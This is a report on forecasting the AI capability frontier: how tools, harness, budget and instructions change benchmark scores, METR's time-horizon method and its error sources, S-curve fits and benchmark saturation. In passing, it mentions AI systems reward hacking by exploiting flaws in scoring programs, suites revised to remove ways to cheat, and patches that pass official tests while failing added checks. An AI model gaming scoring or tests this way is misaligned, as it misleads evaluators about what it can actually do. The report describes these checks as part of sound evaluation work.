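# Forecasting the AI capability frontier when task difficulty depends on tools and environment

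## What a forecast of the capability frontier has to specify

The AI capability frontier is the set of hardest tasks that the best AI systems of a given date complete at a stated success rate. Forecasting it means estimating which tasks AI systems will complete by some future date, how often, and at what cost. Governments and AI companies want such estimates because a law or a safety test takes months or years to prepare, and the systems it addresses change in the meantime. Forecasters usually plot the scores of successive systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and extend the line.

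That method treats task difficulty as constant, but the same model can solve or fail a task depending on its tools, its budget, and how clear its instructions are. A forecast that omits these conditions cannot be judged right or wrong, because it doesn't specify which results would confirm or refute it.

### One bug under several conditions

SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real reports of problems in large Python libraries, such as a function that returns a wrong result. The AI system receives a report and the library's code, and has to find the fault and submit a patch. Tests that the system has not seen then check whether the patch works.

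Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much being able to run code helps an AI system fix 200 SWE-bench bugs. Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 64% of them when it could run the project's tests and 63% when it could not. More than half of the repairs took a single edit, with or without the tests. Most of the patches that failed the official tests had passed the tests Claude Code chose for itself, so running those tests gave no warning of the failure.

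A model's success at proving theorems can depend heavily on whether it can run code. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 72 theorems to be proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model proved 43 or 44 of them, depending on the run, but only 4 when the researchers removed both of its ways of running Lean code. Accepted proofs by the strongest model in the study had a median length of 319 lines, and Lean rejects a whole proof if one step is wrong.

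A search tool helps when the missing knowledge lies outside the library. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without web search on 500 software tasks, many of which require such knowledge. Seven of the eight scored higher on average with search, but the score fell in 10 of the 32 comparisons of one model on one type of task. In one failure, the model searched for a newer version of the web framework Django than the project used and wrote a fix that did not fit. Scores also depend on whether a model uses the tool it has. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program went from 48.5 to 56.7 points when its instructions urged it to search.

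A larger budget can allow more attempts. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs. It fixed 27.9% on the first attempt and 36.3% within two, having seen the failed patch and test output before the second. New bugs often come without a test that reports the failure, so users may see a smaller gain. A larger budget can also allow longer attempts. Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only after a system had used 10 million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the system's ability.

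The wording of the report matters at least as much. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four programs on 48 computer tasks, each written in one complete and six incomplete versions. Systems succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. Nobody answered the systems' questions, so a run that stopped to ask counted as a failure. Models can do better when someone answers them, as in *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which shortened the SWE-bench reports and let models question a simulated user who knew the full text. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at this of the models tested, recovered to 89% of its score on the complete reports, though the models asked only when told to. *CodeScout* (2026) describes a preliminary step that fills in the bug report, which raised the number of SWE-bench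 Verified bugs that Qwen3 Coder fixed from 183 to 207.

### What succeeds or fails

Scores differed within each of these comparisons even though the researchers used the same model, so a score describes a larger system that includes the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this the configured system and defines it as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment and U is the user who sets the goal.

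The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and other data and produces an output. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory, runs its loop of actions and determines when to stop. Many papers call it a scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. *Tools* are the operations that the harness lets the model call, such as a command line, a file editor, a web search or a proof checker. The *environment* is the setting in which the system does the task, including files, websites, other people, the feedback available and the consequences of mistakes. The *budget* is the tokens, money, time, computing power or number of parallel agents that the system may use. Zhu and Cai place spending limits inside the harness, but it is better for a forecaster to list the budget separately, because anyone can raise it without changing the software.

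These categories overlap. A code runner is a tool, but Lin and colleagues disabled it partly through the environment, by leaving out other software that the project needs to run. A user who writes a vague report is part of the environment in the sense above, although Zhu and Cai give the user a separate letter. It matters more that a forecaster states each condition than which category they put it in.

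The division changes how one reads a rising score. Zhu and Cai observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task or access to a more consequential environment, and that none of these implies another. If scores on bug fixing doubled in a year because developers let their systems spend ten times as much per bug, extending the trend assumes another tenfold rise in spending next year, whereas if better models caused the doubling, it assumes that models will improve by a similar amount again.

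### The logistic success curve

To put such conditions on one scale, researchers have borrowed from the design of exams. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together, from the record of who solved what. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability $p$ that a system of ability $\theta$ completes a task of difficulty $\beta$:

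$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-\beta, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the left-hand side is their natural logarithm, the log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The plot of $p$ against ability is an S-shaped logistic curve.

If a bug has a difficulty of 2 and an AI system has an ability of 1, the log-odds of a fix are −1, which is a 27% chance. A better tool that adds 1.5 to the log-odds, bringing them to 0.5, raises the chance to 62%. One analyst may record this as an ability of 2.5 and a difficulty of 2, and another as an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. Both get 62%, and data on this bug alone can't show which is right, because the chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

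The choice matters when the forecast covers another task. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of fixing a harder bug, of difficulty 4, without the tool. If the tool raised the system's ability, that chance rises to 18%. If the tool only made the original bug easier, the chance stays at 5%. Real tools often help on some kinds of task and not on others. Being able to run code raised the log-odds of success by about 0.04 on the bugs that Lin and colleagues used (from 63% to 64%) and by about 3.2 on the theorems that Arnal and colleagues used (from 4 of 72 to 43 of 72). The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but no single bonus for "can run code" comes close to fitting both results. Counting a tool as ability is safe only within a type of task where the tool helps about equally across tasks.

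In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by splitting ability into model and harness parts, so that the log-odds equal model ability plus harness ability minus difficulty. They fitted this equation to public results on coding benchmarks, then predicted the results of held-out pairings of model and harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure 93% of the time, against 85% for a baseline that used only how often other systems had solved each task. They warn that adding the two abilities may stop working as companies train models for particular harnesses.

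The same change of harness can help one model and hurt another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a full set of tools with a bare command line. On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral-Medium-3.5 dropped from 68.6% to 45.4%, about 1.0 in log-odds, while Nemotron-3 550B rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, about 0.2 in log-odds.

The shape of the curve also makes percentages misleading near the top. A gain of 1.5 in log-odds turns 27% into 62% but 95% into only 99%, so large improvements barely show on a benchmark where leading systems already score that high. Researchers call this saturation. Difficulty therefore needs a unit that remains useful after any single benchmark saturates. Ge and colleagues cite evidence that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. This is the idea behind the time horizon,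 which is the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks a system completes at a stated success rate.

### Seven things to state

A forecast is checkable if two people who disagree about it today would agree, once its date arrives, on whether it came true. To be checkable, a forecast of the capability frontier must specify seven things.

1. *Task type.* "Fixing bugs" covers a great deal. The average solution in SWE-bench Verified changes about 12 lines in one or two files, and the average in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues changes about 1,040 lines in 11 files. The forecaster should name a benchmark or give a rule for drawing new tasks.

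2. *Success rate.* A rate of 50% might mean that every task is a coin toss or that the system always solves half of them. Repeated runs of one model in one harness on 45,769 coding tasks, which *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) analyzes, came out nearer to the latter: the system solved 49.8% of the tasks on every try, 32.5% on none and 17.7% on some. With fewer than five tries per task on average, "every try" is still some way from certainty. The forecast should give the number of attempts allowed.

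3. *Harness.* Either a named version, which keeps results comparable over time, or the best harness available on the date, which is closer to what "frontier" means. AISI uses a simple harness for its cybersecurity tests so that it can compare models, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

4. *Budget.* AISI also caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, and Arnal and colleagues cap theirs at $200. The two kinds of cap age differently, because a dollar buys more tokens as prices fall.

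5. *Environment.* This includes the wording of the instructions, the feedback during the work, and access to the internet. Chen and colleagues had to block the original project's pages so that a search could not simply turn up the published fix. Instructions can even reorder the competitors. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the two GPT-5.6 models led the field of five on complete instructions and came fourth and fifth on incomplete ones.

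6. *Who verifies success.* Hidden tests and task descriptions can disagree. An inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, which *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts, found that 10% of the descriptions left out information the solver needed, such as an exact name. Tests can also pass bad work. The audit in *TestJack* (2026) includes two tasks on which every audited run passed the official tests and failed an added check that the reference solution passes. The standard itself can decide the result: when Huang and colleagues left the rules of a task unstated, systems finished the work in 77.5% of runs, and every one of those runs broke a rule, so the success rate was zero.

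7. *Date.* The forecast needs a deadline, and it needs to settle whether a model that its developer has not released counts.

"AI will soon be able to fix most software bugs" leaves all seven unspecified. A more specific forecast is that by June 30, 2027, at least one publicly available model, running in its developer's own coding program, will fix at least 80% of 200 bugs on the first attempt. The bugs are drawn at random from reports that users filed with public Python projects after the model's release. The system gets the original report and a working copy of the project, has no web access, and can spend at most $20 per bug. A fix counts if it passes the project's tests and a maintainer who does not know where it came from accepts it. A forecaster can assign a probability to this forecast, and anyone with $4,000 per system and maintainers willing to review the fixes can score it in July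 2027.

Some benchmarks already specify most of the conditions a forecast needs. Arnal and colleagues fix the version of Lean, describe their harness, block internet access during runs and put each proof through two separate checkers in a clean workspace. Under those rules, GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of 341 theorems. A forecast about that benchmark has to add little more than a score and a date, but scoring the forecast costs money. Arnal and colleagues spent about $125,600 on their runs of nine models.

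A more precise forecast covers fewer situations. A system could meet the bug forecast above and still be of little use to people who write vague bug reports, so a forecaster who cares about those people needs a separate forecast that specifies a different environment.

Several kinds of evidence bear on such a statement. Repeated tests show a trend, usually under one harness and one budget. The history of saturated benchmarks shows how quickly models mastered earlier tests, which is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has tested. Experiments that change the harness, the budget or the environment isolate one cause, but newer models soon replace the ones tested. Records of agents at work cover real settings but lack a controlled comparison. Expert forecasts, base rates (how often something happened in comparable past cases) and scenarios reach further ahead, but they rest on judgments about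 which cases are comparable and which causes will dominate. Each kind of evidence helps specify only some of the seven entries, so a forecaster has to combine them.

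## Trends in repeated tests: the time-horizon record

The most widely used series of repeated tests comes from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). METR runs successive AI systems on a common set of computer tasks and reports a time horizon for each, usually at a 50% success rate. The horizon of the leading systems has doubled every few months, and many forecasts of AI progress, including the scenario *AI 2027*, rely on this trend.

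### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, which its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained pieces of work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The easiest are like looking up a fact on the web, and the hardest take a specialist more than a working day. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Debugging a complex system qualifies as a long task, because each repair exposes a problem that nobody could have looked for earlier.

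METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task's human time is four hours. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

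The testers have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

For the AI runs, METR's researchers first choose a harness by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the limit was too tight, and whether the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. The process takes one to two weeks per model.

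The results for each system $j$ go into a logistic regression, in which $p_j(t)$ is the probability that the system completes a task of human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The number $\alpha_j$ reflects the system's ability, and $\beta_j$ is the amount of log-odds that the system loses each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39:

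$$h_{50}=2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j},\qquad h_{80}=2^{(\alpha_j-1.39)/\beta_j}=h_{50}\cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta_j}$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original study, found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, a system with a two-hour 50% horizon completes 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the estimate.

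A system's success rate still varies from task to task near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is the number of months the fitted horizon takes to double. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates are used only in this step, so the logistic fit does not assume steady growth.

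### The record from 2025 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested models on 170 tasks, starting with GPT-2 from 2019. They estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the six years, with signs of faster growth in 2024. An exponential trend fitted the data far better than a straight-line or hyperbolic one.

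METR released version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or ways for a system to cheat. METR then compared the two versions.

| | Version 1 (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks timed with people | 6 | 5 |
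| Doubling time, 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 (95% interval) | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2019 is the same in both columns partly because METR did not rerun its oldest models and carried their old figures over. For the period since 2023, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year at the old suite's doubling time of 165 days, and sevenfold at the new suite's 131 days. METR considers the new suite better, but says that the two probably have slightly different mixes of difficulty. Two forecasters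 who chose different suites in good faith would have estimated noticeably different growth rates.

The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting year. In version 1.1, it is 196 days when the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. The horizon has grown from a few seconds to hours since 2019, and over such a wide range a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits well even if the slope changed near the end.

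Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), and warned that its test suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

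On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

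The November figure roughly matches the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on version 1.1. A 40-hour horizon 11 months later is 7.5 times as long, or one doubling every 3.8 months. Because the two horizons come from different task suites, the comparison can only show that the pace did not collapse in 2026.

### Why intervals widen at the top

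The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5 to 66 hours, is wide because the suite had few tasks it could not do. The position of the logistic curve depends on where a system's successes give way to failures. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few to set an upper limit.

Suppose a suite contains ten 16-hour tasks and the slope is 0.6, as above. On average, a system would solve 2.7 of them if its true horizon were 5 hours, 4.4 if it were 12 hours, 6.3 if it were 30 hours and 7.7 if it were 66 hours. Chance, including which ten tasks are in the suite, moves the count by one or two in either direction. A system that solves five could therefore easily have a horizon of 12 hours or of 30. Shorter tasks help rule out low values, because a 5-hour system would fail many three-hour tasks that a stronger one passes. They do much less to rule out high values.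 The longest tasks in version 1.1 take a person about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 lies beyond anything METR tested.

Running the model more often on the same tasks does little to narrow the interval. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. Six runs of one model on one task therefore provide much less information than runs on six different tasks would.

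Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. Version 1.1 doubled their number, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. A few months later, the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, as METR was adding tasks more slowly than models were learning to solve them.

Timing people on long tasks also takes many hours. Four attempts at each of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1, at eight hours or more per attempt, would take about 1,000 hours of skilled work. METR has human timings for only five of these tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Lee reports that David Rein, a researcher at METR, stressed how noisy the figure for Opus 4.6 was.

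Forecasters should therefore give little weight to any single new point. The jump from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 looked like a doubling in two months, but with an interval that wide, the true increase could have been much smaller, or larger.

### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its intervals by recomputing the horizon many times on resampled tasks and runs, treating the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, drops this assumption. It allows for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks for which METR had only an estimate, and calculates how these affect the horizons and the doubling time.

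The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. A tester who gives up after six hours is evidence that the task is long, and METR's average leaves that evidence out.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one tester and another moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported 12 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 28.

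The doubling time does not change if every human time is wrong by the same factor $k$. Every horizon is then wrong by that factor too, and because $\log_2(kh)=\log_2 k+\log_2 h$, the trend line moves up or down but keeps the same slope.

*Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) argues that METR's human times rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This objection has less force against the doubling time, which would still be right if those testers were faster than ordinary programmers by the same factor on every task, although the horizons would be too short.

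A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for one because METR has not yet shared the necessary data. Such a bias could arise if METR had stronger testers on the harder tasks. Suppose the testers on the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those on the one-hour tasks. An eight-hour task would then take the one-hour testers 16 hours, so a measured rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would be four doublings instead of three. If the rise took a year, the true doubling time would be three months instead of the measured four.

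Estimated times can cause the opposite error. If experts overestimate the time for long tasks by more than for short ones, progress looks faster than it is. This matters more for the November 2026 suite, where most human times are estimates, than for the data ErnestScribbler reanalyzed.

### Human time and difficulty

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$, fitted to the data and shared by all systems. In a fuller version, they used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, with human time as a predictor that can be wrong for any one task. It also accounts for the tendency of tasks from the same family to be hard or easy together.

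The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

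To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. Both of their versions scored better on average than the straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. The correction to the 50% horizon matters less for current systems, whose horizons are many hours long.

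Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line formula seems to have been tracking ability, but with somewhat inaccurate conversions to minutes in the flat region. Extending METR's line therefore extends a trend in ability on this kind of task. Converting the result to a task length requires the relation between ability and human time, which version 1.1 gives only up to about 30 hours.

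### Testing the S-curve

Some researchers have looked for signs that the exponential trend is already ending. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve is $h=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)$, where $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. It looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its turning point, and then levels off. The best fit puts the turning point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

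The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But the two curves were fitted to minimize different errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge, Bastani and Bastani minimized errors in minutes. A 20-minute miss is small for GPT-5 but larger than GPT-4's whole horizon, so the newest few models dominated their fit. They acknowledge that they measured the errors on the same 15 models they used to fit the curve, and they describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are.

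Models that METR has measured since allow a test of the logistic curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so a turning point in June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the time horizon at that date. On version 1 of METR's suite, the leading models released on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes and Grok 4 at 109, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Version 1.1 gave higher figures for the models of that period, and interpolating between o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes) puts the ceiling between five and six hours.

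The plateau that the curve implied for 2026 did not happen. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, Claude Mythos Preview about 16, and GPT-6 Astra about 40, roughly seven times the more generous ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to that ceiling, but the later models are far above it.

The same paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and later training in step-by-step reasoning before answering, and fits an S-curve to each. The fitted turning points are November 21, 2024 for base models and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections nearly match METR's original exponential until about July 2026, then flatten. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a little over five hours in July 2026. METR had already measured 12 hours in February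 2026, so the model's projections were too low even before they began to flatten.

The failed forecast doesn't refute the idea behind the two-part model. Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points keeps growing until the last one turns, then levels off. A long exponential could therefore be a series of separate advances, each of which runs out, and growth would stop if no new one arrived. But a forecaster can't tell from past horizons when that will happen. METR declined to fit an S-curve for a related reason. Before its turning point, an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The estimate of June 2025 turned out to be an example of this.

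### What extending the line assumes

Suppose the best systems had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month (160 hours) in late June 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. With the original doubling time of seven months, it would reach them in January 2028 and early 2030. If the starting horizon were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates would shift by only about four months at the faster pace. For a forecast of more than a year, the doubling time therefore matters far more than the exact horizon of the latest model. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the slower pace to project that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

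All these dates assume that new, longer tasks keep the same relation between human time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why they should. In their notation the 50% horizon of a system is

$$\log_2 h_{50}=f^{-1}(\alpha/\beta)$$

so if ability grows at a constant rate, the speed of the horizon depends on how steep $f$ is. Where $f$ is half as steep as before, the horizon doubles twice as fast, and where $f$ is twice as steep, it doubles half as fast. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this can happen in METR's own data.

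Many long projects consist largely of steps that are no harder than those in short ones, so a 400-hour project might be little harder than a 40-hour one for a system that rarely makes uncorrected mistakes. But long projects usually involve things that METR's tasks leave out. Witkin quotes METR's own list, which includes working with other people or agents, managing scarce resources, being penalized for a single mistake, and judging quality where no program can score the result. Few projects that last months involve none of these. If a suite keeps excluding them, its month-long tasks will be of a kind that is rare in practice, and a system could reach a one-month horizon on it without being able to do most month-long jobs.

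The gap already appears on shorter tasks. A system with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, but agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In other fields, human time may not track difficulty at all. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) concluded that this might be true of video understanding.

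Extending the line also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. AI companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to it. From a low base, that share can grow much faster than a company can build data centers, but it can't exceed 100%. The post therefore expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of computing power. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

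*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organization Epoch AI, gives some support to this account. It found faster growth on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure tests models without external tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so its trend is probably faster than the trend for work that needs a human judge.

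More recently, researchers have disagreed about how much AI itself contributes to faster AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) recounts two assessments of Anthropic, whose internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, by METR's estimate. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but they did not determine how much came from AI.

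The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If spending is the main cause, the doubling time will stay at 3.6 months only if budgets keep growing at the recent rate, and it will lengthen when investors or chip factories can't keep up. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, better models speed up the work on their successors, and the doubling time could shorten. METR's chart records release dates and task results but no research inputs, so choosing between the explanations requires other evidence.

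## Saturated benchmarks and attempts to join them on one scale

METR's suite began to run out of hard tasks in 2026, and most benchmarks reach that point sooner. To get a trend longer than a year or two, a forecaster therefore has to put old and new benchmarks on one scale. This requires assumptions that can be only partly checked against the scores, and progress can look steady or accelerating depending on which assumptions the forecaster makes.

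### What a saturated benchmark hides

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI lists both models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems. On OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a contest for strong American high-school students, o3 scored 84% and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 25%. A forecaster who saw only the OTIS scores would have concluded that progress in mathematics had nearly stopped.

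A test that is too hard hides progress in the same way. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, scores rose from 0% to 3% on FrontierMath but from 6% to 58% on the contest problems.

Chance makes estimates of ability less precise when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 500 independent tasks and a system solves 97% of them. The 95% interval for its score is narrow, from 95.5% to 98.5%, but in log-odds it runs from 3.1 to 4.2. For a system that solves half the tasks, the log-odds interval runs only from −0.18 to 0.18, so the benchmark measures the stronger system's ability about a third as precisely.

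Faulty questions make the top of the scale even less useful. If 10% of the questions have a wrong answer key, or tests that reject correct work, no system can score above 90% by answering correctly. A system that scores 88% has solved 97.8% of the sound questions, and one that scores 89% has solved 98.9% of them. The gap in ability is 0.7 in log-odds, but an analyst who doesn't know about the faults would calculate it as 0.1. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the scale, since a system that guesses at random scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

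### How many benchmarks are saturated

Researchers have used "saturated" loosely, sometimes for a benchmark on which models match people and sometimes for one on which scores have stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant rather than saturated, because a better kind of model might still pull ahead on it.

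Their index takes the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a benchmark with $n$ questions, and compares the gap with the error one would expect from chance:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}}$$

The index is 1 when the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high saturation.

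A review of 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 found 190 benchmarks. It kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, public documentation, current leaderboards and appearances in at least five reports, then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old, and 29 of them had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

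The count of 29 depends on the formula's use of $\sqrt n$, where ordinary sampling theory would use $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. A benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 88% has an index of 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$, its index is 0.03, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to $n$, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that half are saturated.

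The formula also tests only the first of the two conditions, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that score between 8% and 10% on the same 400 questions would get an index of 0.95, even though scores could still rise a lot.

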